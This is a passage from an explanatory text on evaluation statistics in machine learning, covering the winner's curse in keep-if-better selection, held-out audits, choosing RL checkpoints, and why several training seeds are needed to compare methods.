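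The results conflict on whether keep-if-better makes a model worse when few changes help. Hu and Tang saw a loss of 5.4 points on Banking77 in exploratory runs with three seeds. In their main study, with eight seeds, the loss was 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

The available improvements can explain most of the remaining difference between the results. Shawn's experiments had either one very large improvement, which any reasonable test would accept, or none worth finding. TREC had several moderate improvements, and a strict test misses many of those. The comparison is also indirect, because Hu and Tang did not include the published version of PACE in their whole runs. An earlier variant with adjustable bets accepted nothing with 16 items. With 64 items on TREC, it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for keep-if-better.

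A strict test is therefore a good choice when nearly all proposed changes are harmful, or when every unnecessary change creates extra work, such as a new safety review, but a poor one when many modest improvements are available and the test set is small.

### Testing only the start and the finish

A developer who can't remove luck from each decision can still measure the overall gain without bias. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items that the search never used, and used them to score only the original instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds. This takes 128 scored answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

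The method works because the developer doesn't use the 64 items until the search is over, so no instruction can have been chosen for its luck on them. If the developer used the result to decide which instruction to keep, the items would become selection items and the winner's curse would return.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain measured on those items overstated the true gain by an average of 10.8 points. The audit removed this bias and reduced the typical error (root mean square) of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that error is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. An audit of this size can therefore expose a large false gain but can't reliably confirm a true gain of typical size. With 128 audit items the typical error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that resolving a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

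The score from a large selection set can be more accurate than the score from a small audit. With 256 selection items, the loop's own estimate had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for an audit on 64 unused items. The audit was right on average, but its sampling noise was larger than the bias it removed.

An audit also can't correct for a grader that makes the same mistakes on the unused items.

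### Choosing among saved policies

In reinforcement learning, the candidates are often checkpoints, copies of the policy saved during training. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AI research agents that built and trained a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game. The agents compared many checkpoints in simulated games, where a random seed determines the luck. The checkpoint that scored best appeared to have gained 1.2 to 2.1 points, but on new seeds it was 0.7 points worse.

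The agents then required each new version to pass another test on seeds that had not been used to choose it. Over 20 days, 23 successive versions raised the share of simulated games won from 1.9% to 41.5%, measured on unseen seeds. This shows that a search that keeps the best-scoring version can make large, real improvements.

However, new seeds remove only the luck of the selection. One version won 24.2% of the simulated games, almost twice as many as the previous version, but its rating against people fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The agents attributed the fall to failures in the software that connected it to the game and to an early-game weakness that the simulated test had hidden.

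Many developers don't choose a checkpoint at all and simply keep the last one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of choosing. They trained policies with PPO in seven simulated environments, such as landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs, with 30 seeds in each. The three rules were:

- **Last:** keep the final policy.
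- **Training data:** keep the policy with the highest average return over the latest 50 training episodes.
- **Validation:** pause regularly to run five extra episodes with the current policy, and keep the policy with the highest average. This added about 20% to the cost of training.

To judge the choices, they estimated each policy's true return from 500 starting situations that the validation rule had not used.

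Validation picked a better policy than either of the other rules in about 66% of comparisons. It helped most when performance had fallen far from its peak. Excluding ties, the policy it picked beat the last policy in 66% of cases after a small drop, 95% after a moderate drop and 100% after a large one. In stable environments such as the spacecraft landing, the last policy was usually good enough.

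Training data were less useful, although they required no extra runs and covered ten times as many episodes. Those episodes came from several successive policies, so their average did not describe any single policy. The learner had also used the same episodes to compute its updates.

Five episodes are very few for judging a policy, but they were enough here, presumably because the good and bad checkpoints differed greatly in quality. This fits the formula for the winner's curse, in which most of the winner's lead is real when $s$ is much larger than $e$. However, the researchers chose the number of episodes and the 20% because those settings gave the most accurate choices in the same experiments, so the results may slightly overstate the advantage of validation.

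### Testing every update

Reward profiling applies the keep-if-better rule to policy-gradient learning. It tests the policy during training and accepts an update only if the new policy scores better. How much this helps depends on the size of the changes.

Suppose an update raises the success rate from 50% to 51%, and the learner tests the old and new policies 100 times each. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the new policy scores higher only about 56% of the time. An update that lowers the rate to 49% would still score higher than the old policy about 44% of the time. A reliable test would take tens of thousands of trials.

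If an update instead cuts the success rate from 50% to 20%, the same test will almost always detect it. Testing each update can therefore protect a learner from large drops in performance, but it can't distinguish small improvements from small declines without an impractical number of trials.

### Why one trained policy cannot prove a method

A developer may also want to know whether a training method is better, for example whether a new reward produces better agents. Testing one trained policy a thousand times shows precisely how good that policy is, but not how good the next policy trained by the same method would be, because the initial weights, task order and random choices during training all affect the result.

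If a method's training runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and single test episodes with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$, the average over $m$ runs with $k$ test episodes each has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{mk}$$

More episodes per run reduce only the second term. Suppose the runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and the success rate is around 50%:

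| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error of the method's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.2 points |

Suppose a developer trains one policy with each of two equally good methods and tests each policy 1,000 times. Half the time, the two scores will differ by 5 points or more. A 5-point difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.03) in a test that accounts only for variation between episodes. The two policies probably do differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that one method is better.

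In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The model scored 0.520 with the first reward and 0.549 with the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference does not show that the bonus helped, because when the researchers repeated the training with three seeds of the first reward, those runs differed from one another by more than the two rewards did. They concluded that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing rewards.

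Running a method with several seeds lets researchers estimate this variation. Suppose five runs succeed 47%, 48%, 52%, 55% and 58% of the time. The average is 52%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 58%. A single run at 58% would have looked like a clear win over an older method known to average 50%, but the interval includes 50%, so the new method might be no better.

If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the sample-size formula given earlier implies that detecting a 5-point difference between two methods would take about 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 98. Few developers can afford that many training runs for a large language model, so they often can't tell whether a small change to a training method helps.

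In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages for comparisons with few runs. Their software library, RLiable, draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. When a study covers many tasks, RLiable redraws the runs within each task and combines them all.

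They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging, so one very lucky run has little effect. These methods make better use of the available runs, but they can't replace missing ones. If a method fails in one run out of ten and a developer has only three runs, there is a 73% chance that none of them failed. In that case, resampling the three runs will never produce a failure.

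Publishing only the best run overstates the method's performance, which is the winner's curse again. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 7.7 points above the method's average. But for a developer who needs only one good policy, most of that lead is real, because some runs produced better policies than others. The developer can keep the best policy and test it again on new tasks to measure how good it is.
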